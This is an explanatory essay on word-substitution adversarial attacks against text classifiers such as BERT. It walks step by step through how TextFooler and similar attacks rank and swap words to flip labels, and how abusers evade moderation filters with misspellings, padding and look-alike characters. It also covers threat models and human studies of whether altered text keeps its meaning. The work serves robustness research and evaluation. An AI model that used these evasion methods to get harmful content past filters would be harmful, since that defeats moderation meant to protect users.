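# Is imperceptible word substitution the right threat model for text robustness?

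## What a word-substitution attack is and what it assumes about the attacker

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary messages, and social networks use them to find abuse. The standard example in research is labeling film reviews as positive or negative. A word-substitution attack (some papers write "synonym-substitution attack") starts from a text that a classifier labels correctly and replaces words with similar words until the label changes. Since about 2018, researchers have mostly used these attacks to measure the robustness of text classifiers, which is their ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody deliberately alters the input.

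In an early word-substitution attack, described in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), a program altered a review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". A classifier had labelled the original negative with 78% confidence. The program replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying" and swapped two milder words, and the classifier then labelled the review positive with 60% confidence. Hardly any reader would take the new version for praise. Whether the failure is also a security problem depends on who would make such swaps and why.

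### The parts of a threat model

Security researchers set out their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model: a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and of what counts as success. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, worked out the parts for attacks on machine-learning systems. For text they come to roughly these:

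- The goal. An untargeted attacker is content with any wrong label, while a targeted attacker needs a particular one. For a classifier with only two labels the two goals coincide.
- The starting text. The attacker may write something from scratch, pick a convenient existing text, or have to work with one that chance has drawn from the data.
- The allowed changes. At one extreme the attacker may make only changes that a person could not detect with the original alongside. At the other there is no restriction at all. In between lie rules such as "the content must survive".
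- Knowledge and queries. A white-box attacker knows the inside of the model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at what comes back, perhaps a limited number of times. What comes back may be a confidence score for each label or just the verdict, pass or reject; the second case is decision-only access.
- The judge. Somebody, or some piece of software, has to decide that the altered text still counts as a fair test and not as a different text with a different right answer.

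Gilmer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. In most of the research they surveyed, the defender does, so the model has to withstand any attack devised later.

### From pixels to words

The idea came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f output a wrong label l of their choosing, so that f(x + r) = l. The changes they found were too small to see, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples". A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe that needs only one step:

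η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J measures the error of a model with parameters θ on an image x whose true label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which a small shift to each pixel increases the error, and the attack shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in that direction. In the demonstration, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the label changing from "panda" to "gibbon". Such small shifts can change the label because their effects add up across pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output changes by εmn, and n is many thousands for an image.

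In these experiments, if nobody could tell the altered image from the original, the same label was right for both, and no one needed to check. Szegedy and colleagues used invisibility to justify the labels in this way. Later papers turned it into a claim about attackers, who supposedly had to avoid notice. Gilmer and colleagues found the same "standard rules" in well over fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it only within a small numerical distance ε.

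Text has no equivalent of an imperceptible pixel change. A program can brighten a pixel by one part in 255, but readers can see any word that replaces "terrible". Alzantot and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018, writing that in language "all changes are perceptible". *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) still uses the vocabulary of image attacks. It defines an attack as adding "an imperceptible perturbation" Δx with ‖Δx‖ₚ < ε, and defines that norm using the differences between the new words and the old ones. Those differences have no meaning until the words are represented as numbers, and the paper's algorithm never calculates the norm. Instead, it looks up synonyms, on the assumption that they preserve spelling, grammar and meaning.

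"Imperceptible" has come to mean two different things. It can mean that the changed text is indistinguishable from the original, which is impossible when the reader has both versions. It can also mean that the changed text doesn't look suspicious to a reader who never sees the original, which is possible but not guaranteed.

### TextFooler, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built the attack that later work most often takes as its baseline, TextFooler. It looks for a text X_adv that meets two conditions, F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε. F is the classifier, and Sim is a similarity score that has to stay above a threshold. One of their examples is a film review of a single sentence, which the classifier correctly labels negative:

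> The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality.

The program first finds out which words the label hangs on. It deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened sentence to the classifier and records how far the score for the correct label Y falls:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If deleting a word flips the label, the program adds the rise in the other label's score to I(w). It then sorts the words by I(w) and drops function words such as "the" from the list, because removing them from the text would break its grammar.

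Next, the program lists candidates to replace the top word. Jin and colleagues use word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) that other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. The program takes up to 50 nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

A candidate stays on the list only if it is the same part of speech as the word it replaces and the new sentence is close enough to the original. The attack measures closeness with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns whole sentences into vectors.

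The program then queries the classifier with each surviving candidate. If any of them flips the label, it keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and goes on to the next word. The attack fails if the program runs out of words without changing the label.

For the review above, the search ends here:

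> The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality.

Three of the sentence's twelve words have changed, and the classifier now labels it positive. It is still a negative review of the film, though the English is slightly odd.

Across a thousand test reviews of this kind, averaging about 20 words each, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. BERT is a language model that Google published in 2018, and a version trained further for the task was the strongest classifier in the experiment. The ranking step accounts for much of this drop, since accuracy fell only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues had the program change the same share of words but pick them at random. The attack also has to query the classifier many times, on average 166 times for each short review and 1,134 times for each review in the IMDB collection, where the average length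 is 215 words.

The attacker in this experiment starts with someone else's text, drawn at random from a test set, and succeeds if the altered text gets any wrong label. The attacker may only swap words for near neighbours, which rules out rewriting, adding sentences and deliberate misspelling. They can't see inside the model, but they can query it without limit and get confidence scores each time. If queries returned only the label, the ranking step would have almost nothing to rank by, because deleting a single word usually leaves the label unchanged. During the attack, two numerical thresholds determine whether the altered text is similar enough to the original, and people rate a sample of the results only afterwards.

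Other attacks keep most of this profile but differ in how they search and where they get their candidates. Alzantot and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most damaging ones and mutates the offspring. PWWS, by Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database of English. It also replaces names, such as those of people or places, with names of the same type that are common in texts with other labels. It orders the replacements by combining how much each word matters to the classifier with how much damage the best substitute does.

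Two attacks from 2020 get their candidates from BERT, a model trained on a large body of text to fill in missing words. BERT can suggest words that suit the context, but such a word may mean the opposite of the original. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) replaces a word with a blank and has BERT fill it. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that BERT may well turn "the food was good" into "the food was bad", so they discard candidates that lower the sentence-similarity score too far. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word in view while BERT computes its suggestions, because if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits the remaining words just as well. For sentiment tasks, it also uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms.

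The source of an attack's candidate words affects its output. TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE's replacement mode changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". Both changes flipped the label to negative.

### The set of allowed texts

All these programs search a space of permitted rewrites, and it helps to write that space down. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, do so as follows. Let x be a text with words x₁, x₂, …, x_L and correct label y. For each position i, fix a set S(x, i) of words that may stand there, including xᵢ itself. The perturbation set is then

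B(x, y) = { (x̃, y) : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i }

The set contains every text that can be made by choosing one word from the list at each position. Suppose the lists for the review above allowed only "contrived" or "engineered", "situations" or "circumstances", and "totally" or "fully", with every other word fixed. The set would then have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members, including the original. Realistic lists produce much larger sets. Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ permitted versions for an IMDB review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

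The definition gives every member of the set the original's label, y, without anyone checking the members individually. Image research makes the same assumption based on the limits of eyesight, but here it rests on the quality of the synonym lists. These lists depend only on the original text, whereas the attack of Alzantot and colleagues recomputes neighbours from the current altered version, so each swap can allow or rule out further swaps. Jia and colleagues call the result "a hard-to-define attack surface" and fix the lists in advance, which makes it possible to compute a certificate, a proof that no member of the set changes the model's answer.

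A list of words is one way to define which rewrites are fair. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks' rules about what a rewrite must preserve into four kinds, and uses Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to show how a rewrite can break each kind.

The first kind of rule requires the text to keep its meaning, so changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" breaks it. The second requires correct grammar, which rules out "Shall I compares thee". The third, overlap, limits how many characters or words may differ from the original. It excludes a version full of stray symbols and digits, even if a reader could decode it with effort. The fourth, non-suspicion, requires the text to look as if nobody had tampered with it. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and is passable grammar,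 but a reader who knows roughly when Shakespeare lived will wonder whether "gonna" was in the original.

An attack can easily meet some of these four constraints without the others, and which ones an attacker has to respect depends on the situation. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone trying to slip a copied essay past a plagiarism checker, who needs good grammar. What looks suspicious also varies with the setting, since a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework might stand out in an academic paper. Synonym attacks, according to their designers, are meant to preserve meaning and grammar and avoid suspicion, and they keep overlap with the original high by changing few words.

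Preserving a text's meaning is usually a stricter requirement than preserving its label. Replacing "dull" with "dreadful" changes what a review says but leaves it negative. The altered review is still valid, because validity requires only that the text keep the property that matters to the task, here a negative opinion. Morris and colleagues give a hypothetical exception, a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

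### Two ways of keeping score

Papers report the outcome of an attack in two main ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the program finds an allowed change that flips the classifier's label. Robust accuracy, or "after-attack accuracy", is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. The denominators differ because researchers normally attack only the inputs that the classifier originally got right.

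TextAttack, an open-source library that packages many of these attacks, has a worked case in its documentation. In TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* a classifier faces 200 film reviews and labels 157 of them correctly, an accuracy of 78.5%. The attack flips 128 of the 157 and fails on 29. The success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%, and the robust accuracy is 29/200, or 14.5%. (The attack in this case edits characters and not whole words, but the arithmetic is the same.) Either number gives the other once the original accuracy is known:

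robust accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Both numbers depend on the classifier, the search program and the rules together. A stronger search finds more flips under the same rules, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. The program may have missed rewrites that would change the classifier's output on the 29 reviews that survived. Looser rules raise the success rate even when the classifier stays the same. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check from TextFooler, BERT's accuracy under attack on short reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. The published settings are also uncertain. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum similarity between swapped words, but Morris and colleagues give 0.5 for the same attack, which allows more distant words.

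### Still in use, and in dispute

Research on these attacks continues. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models in the usual black-box, untargeted setting and found that a word-level attack on Arabic conjunctions cut accuracy by up to 58%. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on networks of linked texts, mainly uses rewrites from a language model, but adds TextFooler, BAE and PWWS because the rewrites may be too noticeable. New attacks of the same type keep appearing, including the evolutionary attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026). Work on proofs of robustness also continues. *S-GBT* (2026) addresses certificates for word substitution, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies a wider but still bounded set,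 which contains every text within a given number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Researchers have also applied word substitution in settings where its assumptions fit less well. *WADBERT* (2026) presents a detector for attacks on websites that takes HTTP requests, the messages browsers send to servers, as input. Its tests include TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE, and the detector's accuracy is between 63% and 84% under the black-box attacks. The paper acknowledges that high similarity scores do not guarantee that an altered request is still valid HTTP or still harmful. A malicious request that no longer works can therefore count as a successful evasion.

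Researchers disagree sharply about whether word substitution is a realistic threat. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect altered texts, calls word-level attacks "the primary practical threat to NLP systems", because spell-checkers catch typos, while attacks that rewrite whole sentences succeed less often and drift in meaning. Gilmer and colleagues had argued in 2018 that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Critics of text attacks similarly argue that real attackers do not start from a stranger's sentence and restrict themselves to synonyms. They add that the synonyms often fail to preserve the meaning. When Morris and colleagues asked readers whether it had survived TextFooler's changes, the average rating was 3.28 out of 5, where 4 stood for "agree". Defenders answer that researchers need a fixed, bounded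 set of changes to prove that a model is robust and to compare defences. Jia and colleagues also argue that, even without an attacker, a model confused by these swaps has failed to understand something, because people are not confused by them. Part of the disagreement is therefore over whether the test is meant to measure security or comprehension, and many of the papers that use it claim to measure both.

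## Which attackers need to go unnoticed

Word substitution can only measure security if someone has a reason to attack in roughly that way. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such attackers in 2018. They sorted real and plausible attacks into five "action spaces" according to which inputs the attacker could choose from. Most of their examples involve images, video or sound, but the categories apply to text too.

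### Five sets of rules for one abusive post

Suppose somebody wants to post "Dana is a pathetic idiot" on a forum where an automatic filter blocks abuse. The five action spaces give this person very different amounts of freedom in what to write.

- Indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives a text drawn at random from the data, and nobody may be able to tell the altered version from it. No change of wording would qualify. At most, the attacker could replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", which changes the stored text but not what appears on the screen.
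- Content-preserving perturbation. The attacker again has to work with the text received, but may change it as visibly as they like if the content survives. "D4na is a path etic id1ot!!! peace peace" is fine, because it is still clearly this insult to Dana.
- Non-suspicious input. The attacker may write anything that a person would take for a genuine post. "Dana has once again shared her gift for missing the point" would do. So would a remark about the weather, since this rule on its own doesn't require an insult.
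- Content-constrained input. The attacker may write anything that carries the payload. That means any insult to Dana, in any spelling, or any insult to anybody if the attacker is a troll who just wants abuse on the forum.
- Unconstrained input. The attacker may submit anything at all, including a string of random characters, if the filter gets it wrong. Someone who wants to hurt Dana has no use for this, but someone who wants to embarrass the forum's owners might.

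The indistinguishable and content-preserving rules start from a text that the attacker did not choose. Under the other rules there is no original to stay close to, so counting changed words makes no sense. Earlier research on spam similarly distinguished a spammer who has to get one particular message through from one who is happy to get any message through.

TextFooler's rules match none of the five categories in Gilmer and colleagues' list. Anyone who has the original text can see the changes, so they are not indistinguishable. An attacker who only had to preserve the content would not have to stick to synonyms. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar mismatch with the standard rules of image research and attributed it to the weak motivation for those rules, not to a gap in the list.

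For four of the action spaces, Gilmer and colleagues could name an attack that people carry out or plausibly would. Pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match have to keep it watchable while they evade copyright software. Someone who uses a doctored advertisement to command a voice assistant may need the advertisement to sound innocent. Spammers write whatever will get their advertisement across, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition may show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of an attack that requires indistinguishable changes.

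One candidate they considered was a driver who alters a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it. This driver has a motive to keep the plate looking like the original, because the police might stop the car for some other reason. But people can review the photographs, and a misread plate would prompt a review. A spray that overexposes the picture would serve the driver better.

Gilmer and colleagues grant that being less noticeable often helps attackers, who can then deny the attack more easily or keep using it longer before it is detected. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can still try a visible one or start from a different input, and a defence that covers only invisible changes doesn't prevent either.

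Their result comes from a fairly quick search, and one good counterexample would overturn it. They describe their own scenarios as sketches that may miss facts about the systems involved. The conclusion is better supported for word substitution than for images, though, because a swapped word could not be imperceptible even if some attacker needed it to be.

An attacker given a random starting text can also submit it unchanged and hope that the classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, since each made some errors on unaltered inputs, and many increased those errors. A troll with twenty insults could post all of them unchanged and see which ones stay up. Attack success rates for word substitution normally exclude texts that the classifier already gets wrong.

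### The person behind the filter

Most of these attacks have to fool a machine and also reach a human audience, and the attacker's need for stealth depends on that audience. The boxing fans in the pay-per-view case collude with the pirate. They put up with a cropped picture, or a recording of a television screen, because they want to see the match. Similarly, in a text example from Morris and colleagues, readers of an illegally distributed PDF know that someone has altered the file and don't mind as long as the meaning is intact.

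Other readers are neutral, neither helping the attacker nor trying to catch anyone. When somebody posts compromising pictures to harass a person, for example, the victim only has to be recognisable to the people who see the pictures. Similarly, the insult to Dana only has to be clear to other forum members.

A third kind of reader is on guard against deception. Gilmer and colleagues imagine people banned from a building trying to get past face-recognition cameras and security staff who watch for covered faces. Their disguises must look like real faces but need not resemble their own. For text, such readers include examiners, journal referees and search company staff. Google says in its spam policies that it finds violations through automated systems and, where needed, human review, and that offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results.

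Hardly any of these people see the original. Dana's friends see one post, and a referee sees one manuscript. Even the readers in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, had no clean copy. The researchers told them that the paper had been tampered with and asked them to mark the altered paragraph. That made them far more alert than an ordinary referee, but they still had only the text to go by.

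Plagiarism is an exception, because an examiner who suspects copying may well put the source next to the essay. But a closer match is worse for the plagiarist, who therefore wants to change many words, whereas most word-substitution attacks try to change few.

The two senses of "imperceptible", indistinguishable and unsuspicious, can therefore easily come apart. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, show what PWWS, the attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, did to a crude post from a security dataset:

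> I was all over the fucking place because the toaster had tits.

> I was all over the bally topographic because the wassailer have breast.

Seven of the twelve words are the same, but nobody would think a person wrote the second version. The sneer about Dana's gift for missing the point shares only her name with the original insult, yet it looks ordinary. Staying close to the original is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding suspicion. Gilmer and colleagues add that whether people notice a difference depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to. Whether they become suspicious presumably depends on the same things.

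### The argument that attackers don't need to hide

Chen and colleagues think the field went wrong by using altered texts for four purposes at once. In security, the texts reveal weaknesses that matter in practice when a model is used to protect something. In evaluation, they test how a model handles the variety of things users write. In explanation, they help show why a model makes the decisions it does. In augmentation, developers add them to the training data to improve the model. For augmentation, they say, it makes sense to insist on small changes and good English because a developer wants high-quality training examples, which an attacker has no interest in producing.

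In their view, an attacker wants to get past the detector and still convey the malicious meaning. They compare the PWWS output above with how a real abuser might edit the same post, by typing "fuc king" with a space in the middle and adding "peace peace peace" at the end. These edits require no software, and the reader still understands the whole message.

Chen and colleagues also think the usual attacks assume too much access and expertise. The attacks use the model's confidence scores, but someone posting on a social network finds out only whether the post went through. They also query the model hundreds of times for each text, although a site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload, as Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out. And they depend on synonym databases and language models, although anybody can be an attacker and most abusers know nothing about language processing. Chen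 and colleagues cite a 2019 security study of pornographic advertising images, which found that the promoters used simple tricks rather than the elaborate methods from computer vision research.

Of the eleven attack papers they list, three tested attacks on at least one task such as detecting fake news or hate speech. The rest used only tasks such as classifying sentiment or news topics, where it is hard to say who would want to fool the classifier.

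From this they draw up a ranking of what an attack should achieve when the purpose is security:

| Goal | Measure | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the detector | Attack success rate | First |
| Preserve the harmful meaning | Validity, as rated by people | First |
| Save computation and queries | Number of queries to the model | First |
| Change little | Levenshtein distance, a count of single-character edits | Second |
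| Produce good text | Perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text) and grammar errors | Second |

Validity depends on the task here. An altered abusive post must still be abusive, and an altered email that leaks a company's secrets must still leak them, but the rest of the text can change in any way.

The separation of roles leads to an objection to attacks like TextFooler, which use a model's scores but not its internals. Attackers usually see less than that, and developers testing their own model can see everything, so access to scores alone suits neither group particularly well. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that some developers choose to test without looking at the internals even when they could. They also say they don't want to discredit the earlier attacks, which can be very useful for evaluation, explanation and training.

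They infer what attackers want mostly from a few cases. They reproduce five posts from Chinese social media, one of which pads an advertisement for leaked sex photographs with words about swollen gums. Such posts prove that some attackers make no effort to hide their changes, but five hand-picked examples can't establish how common those attackers are. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the same premise, that an attacker only has to evade the automatic moderator while keeping the message recognisable to people.

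Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get more of the response the attacker wants if they are fluent and look natural. They rank quality second only when it conflicts with the goals they rank first. This position is much milder than their paper's title, and it gives those who defend imperceptibility a basis for their case.

### Attackers who have to convince somebody

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, start from the same observation, that malicious text is ultimately meant for people, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They want altered text to be valid, a notion for which they cite Chen and colleagues, but also natural, meaning that readers think a person wrote it. One of their examples is a fake news story that another team altered until it got past a detector, by which point it mentioned "Slut Tower" and "Donald Hobo".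 A reader who reaches those names will not believe the story, so the attack fails even though it fooled the detector. A phishing email, which tries to trick people into giving away passwords or money, fails in the same way if its vocabulary and grammar are odd enough to put them off.

They conclude that human perception should be "a first-class success criterion" for text attacks, and that the published attacks perform poorly on it. In their survey, 60% of the texts produced by nine word-based attacks made readers suspect that a computer had altered them.

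This argument also applies to fake reviews, which earn nothing unless shoppers trust them. Chen and colleagues include fake reviews among their security tasks, but they count an altered fake review as valid if it is still an inauthentic comment. That definition is too loose, because it accepts a garbled review, or one surrounded with repetitions of the word "up" as in their own attack, even though both are unlikely to persuade many shoppers.

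An older version of the case for stealth confuses detection by people with detection by software. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) says that people easily spot invalid words and faulty syntax, that grammar software finds them too, and that practical attacks must therefore be "unperceivable". Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise leave misspelling attacks out of their survey because readers notice them and spell-checkers can undo them. Spell-checkers give even the crudest troll a good reason to avoid typos, but they don't determine whether an attacker needs to fool a person.

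People who pass off machine-written text as their own have a better reason to be subtle. They have a finished text and want to keep most of it, and a teacher or editor may read the result with some suspicion. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which deals with detectors for such text, assumes an attacker who makes trivial changes and keeps the text readable to make the attack as hard for humans to notice as possible. This case is about as close to the rules of word substitution as a realistic one gets. But the teacher has never seen the machine's first version, and the attacker can always generate another.

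### Search rankings and plagiarism

Attackers who manipulate search results also have a reason to go unnoticed, since Google uses human reviewers. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that swaps words in a web page for synonyms until the page ranks higher for a particular query. The attacker sees only the order of the results, so the program collects rankings from the search model, trains an imitation on them and uses the imitation to find the words that matter most. It then tries a synonym for each of these words and keeps the swap if the page moves up. Wu and colleagues want the changes to be imperceptible to human judges, and they warn that existing anti-spam methods may miss such pages.

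In competitive search, the attacker owns the page. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2020) describes a web on which authors keep revising their own documents to move them up the rankings. Its program replaces whole passages while trying to maintain the quality of the content. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) calls such changes "white-hat", as opposed to spamming, as long as they don't degrade the document. The page has to be good enough to pass a reviewer, but how much it differs from an earlier version hardly matters.

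Plagiarism provides the best evidence that word swapping happens outside the laboratory. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, found published scientific papers in which synonyms had replaced the words of standard terms. Artificial intelligence had become "counterfeit consciousness", signal to noise was "flag to clamor", and remaining energy was "leftover vitality". They suspected that the papers' authors had misused software for rewriting, translating or generating text, but had no proof. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, attribute the phrases to paraphrasing tools that people use to escape plagiarism detection. According to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025), a screening program had flagged more than 18,000 articles that each contained at least five different tortured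 phrases, and journals had retracted only 2,900 of them.

These authors had to get past referees, whose job is to be on guard, and they succeeded with wording that any specialist should find absurd. Cabanac and colleagues first came across the phrases by chance. At *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal with the most matches, the median time to accept a paper fell from 108 days for the early 2020 volumes to 25 days for those of early 2021, so its referees may barely have looked at the papers.

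This counts against the view that no real attacker swaps synonyms, and against the view that such an attacker has to be subtle, at least where checking is careless. We don't know how well careful plagiarists do, since the screening program finds only the clumsy ones. The retractions suggest that clumsiness can hurt plagiarists later, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' remark that a less noticeable attack may last longer.

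### Whether the reader has to believe it

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both insist that the harmful content has to survive. Dyrmishi and colleagues also accept that the right criteria depend on the "use case and threat model", and they make an exception for attacks on systems that don't involve or affect people. The disagreement is about what happens once a text has passed the filter. A simple product makes it easier to see:

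expected return per message = P(passes the filter) × P(works on the reader, given that it passes)

An insult works as soon as the reader understands it. If Dana reads "path etic id1ot", it hurts even though she can see that somebody altered the spelling. A moderator who sees the post later will delete it because it is an insult, and would have deleted it with the correct spelling too. Hiding the changes therefore barely raises the second factor, so the attacker should do whatever raises the first.

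A phishing email works only if the reader believes it. Suppose garbled wording gets 90% of messages past the filter but fools 1% of readers, while careful wording gets 30% through and fools 10%. Out of a thousand messages, the garbled wording would fool 9 people and the careful wording 30. An evaluation that measured only how many messages pass the filter would wrongly rank the garbled wording as the stronger attack.

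The two sides differ on whether the reader has to believe the text or only understand it. Chen and colleagues argue mainly from abuse, where understanding is enough, and Dyrmishi and colleagues from fraud and fake news, where the reader must also believe the text. Each side applies its conclusion somewhat too broadly. Dyrmishi and colleagues list hate speech as a threat, but the failure they describe is that readers no longer perceive the text as hateful. This is a loss of validity, which Chen and colleagues would also count as a failure.

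Neither paper measures how much a swindler loses when readers become suspicious. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants were told what computer-altered text was, then read reviews of films and services and said whether they thought a text was computer-altered. But someone can find a review oddly worded and still buy the product. Measuring the second factor would take an experiment that counts clicks, purchases or changed opinions.

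Even if suspicion did attackers serious harm, it would give them a reason to write fluent, plausible text, which is the non-suspicious rule combined with a payload, but no reason to limit themselves to word substitution. A phisher can write such text from scratch, without starting from someone else's sentence or keeping to a list of permitted synonyms. Attackers who do have a text to preserve, such as plagiarists and owners of web pages, may still reorder sentences or replace whole passages, and they choose their own synonyms. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise this last point against an earlier certified defence for search ranking, which assumed that the defender knew the attacker's substitution strategy and word list. They call that assumption unrealistic. Their own method limits how many words the attacker may change but does not fix in advance which words may replace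 them.

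## Whether substituted text keeps its meaning and passes as natural

Since 2020, several research teams have shown human readers the output of word-substitution attacks. Two of their findings seem to conflict because the teams asked different questions about different pieces of text. In one survey, readers labelled TextFooler's altered reviews correctly almost as often as they did unaltered ones. Another team estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning.

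### Ratings of whole texts

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks per dataset from each of two methods, TextFooler and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. They paid ten people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge each attack. The readers saw both versions side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The pass mark was 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

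Some substitutions reverse the meaning of the text. TextFooler changed a description of a film from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", so a classifier that then switches from positive to negative is arguably correct. Other substitutions preserve the sentiment but produce nonsense. In a lukewarm film review, "some clever bits" became "some clever smithereens".

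The readers often disagreed about individual texts, which the score of 3.28 doesn't show. On average, only about five of the ten picked the most popular of the five answers.

Morris and colleagues then looked for settings that readers would accept. They asked people about pairs of words at different levels of cosine similarity and settled on a minimum of 0.9. Keeping that minimum, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity and chose 0.98, where readers on average agreed that the text kept its meaning. They also added LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to reject any swap that introduced an error. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses the same search method as TextFooler with these stricter rules.

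TFAdjusted's average ratings were 4.18 on short film reviews, 4.06 on IMDB and 3.94 on Yelp, a collection of business reviews. TextFooler had succeeded on 85% to 95% of inputs across five datasets, but TFAdjusted succeeded on only 5% to 15%. The word threshold caused most of the drop, since success rose to between 53% and 87% when Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two checks. They concluded that models are "relatively robust" to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar.

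### From single swaps to whole attacks

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested whether individual word swaps preserve meaning. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on Yelp reviews and AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics. They took 100 swaps from each attack and showed each one in an 11-word fragment with the changed word highlighted. Five readers rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). The share of valid swaps was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

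Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every swap in it was. They estimated the share of valid attacks with a short formula:

P(valid attack) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, and q is the share of single swaps that readers accept. For TextFooler q is 0.24, which gives:

- one swap: 0.24, or 24%
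- two swaps: 0.24² = 0.058, or 5.8%
- three swaps: 0.24³ = 0.014, or 1.4%

With nine swaps, about the number TextFooler needs for an AG News item, the estimated chance that the text keeps its meaning is below one in 300,000. Weighted by how many words the attacks changed, the estimated share of successful attacks that preserve meaning is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. The paper's headline, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning, comes from this calculation, and no reader in the study judged a whole altered text.

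Raising q to a power treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they aren't, but argue that the error leads them to overestimate how often every swap in a text is valid. One of their reasons is that readers who see several changes at once are probably harder to satisfy than readers who see one. The other is that three of the four attacks choose their last swap for high sentence similarity, so it tends to be milder than the rest. Unequal chances have a lower product than equal chances with the same average. For example, if a mild swap has a 40% chance of being valid and a harsh one has 8%, both are valid only 3.2% of the time, whereas using their 24% average for each would give 5.8%.

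The second reason has the opposite effect for attacks that need a single swap, because their only swap is also their last. These attacks account for most of the 4%, so their true rate may well be above 24%.

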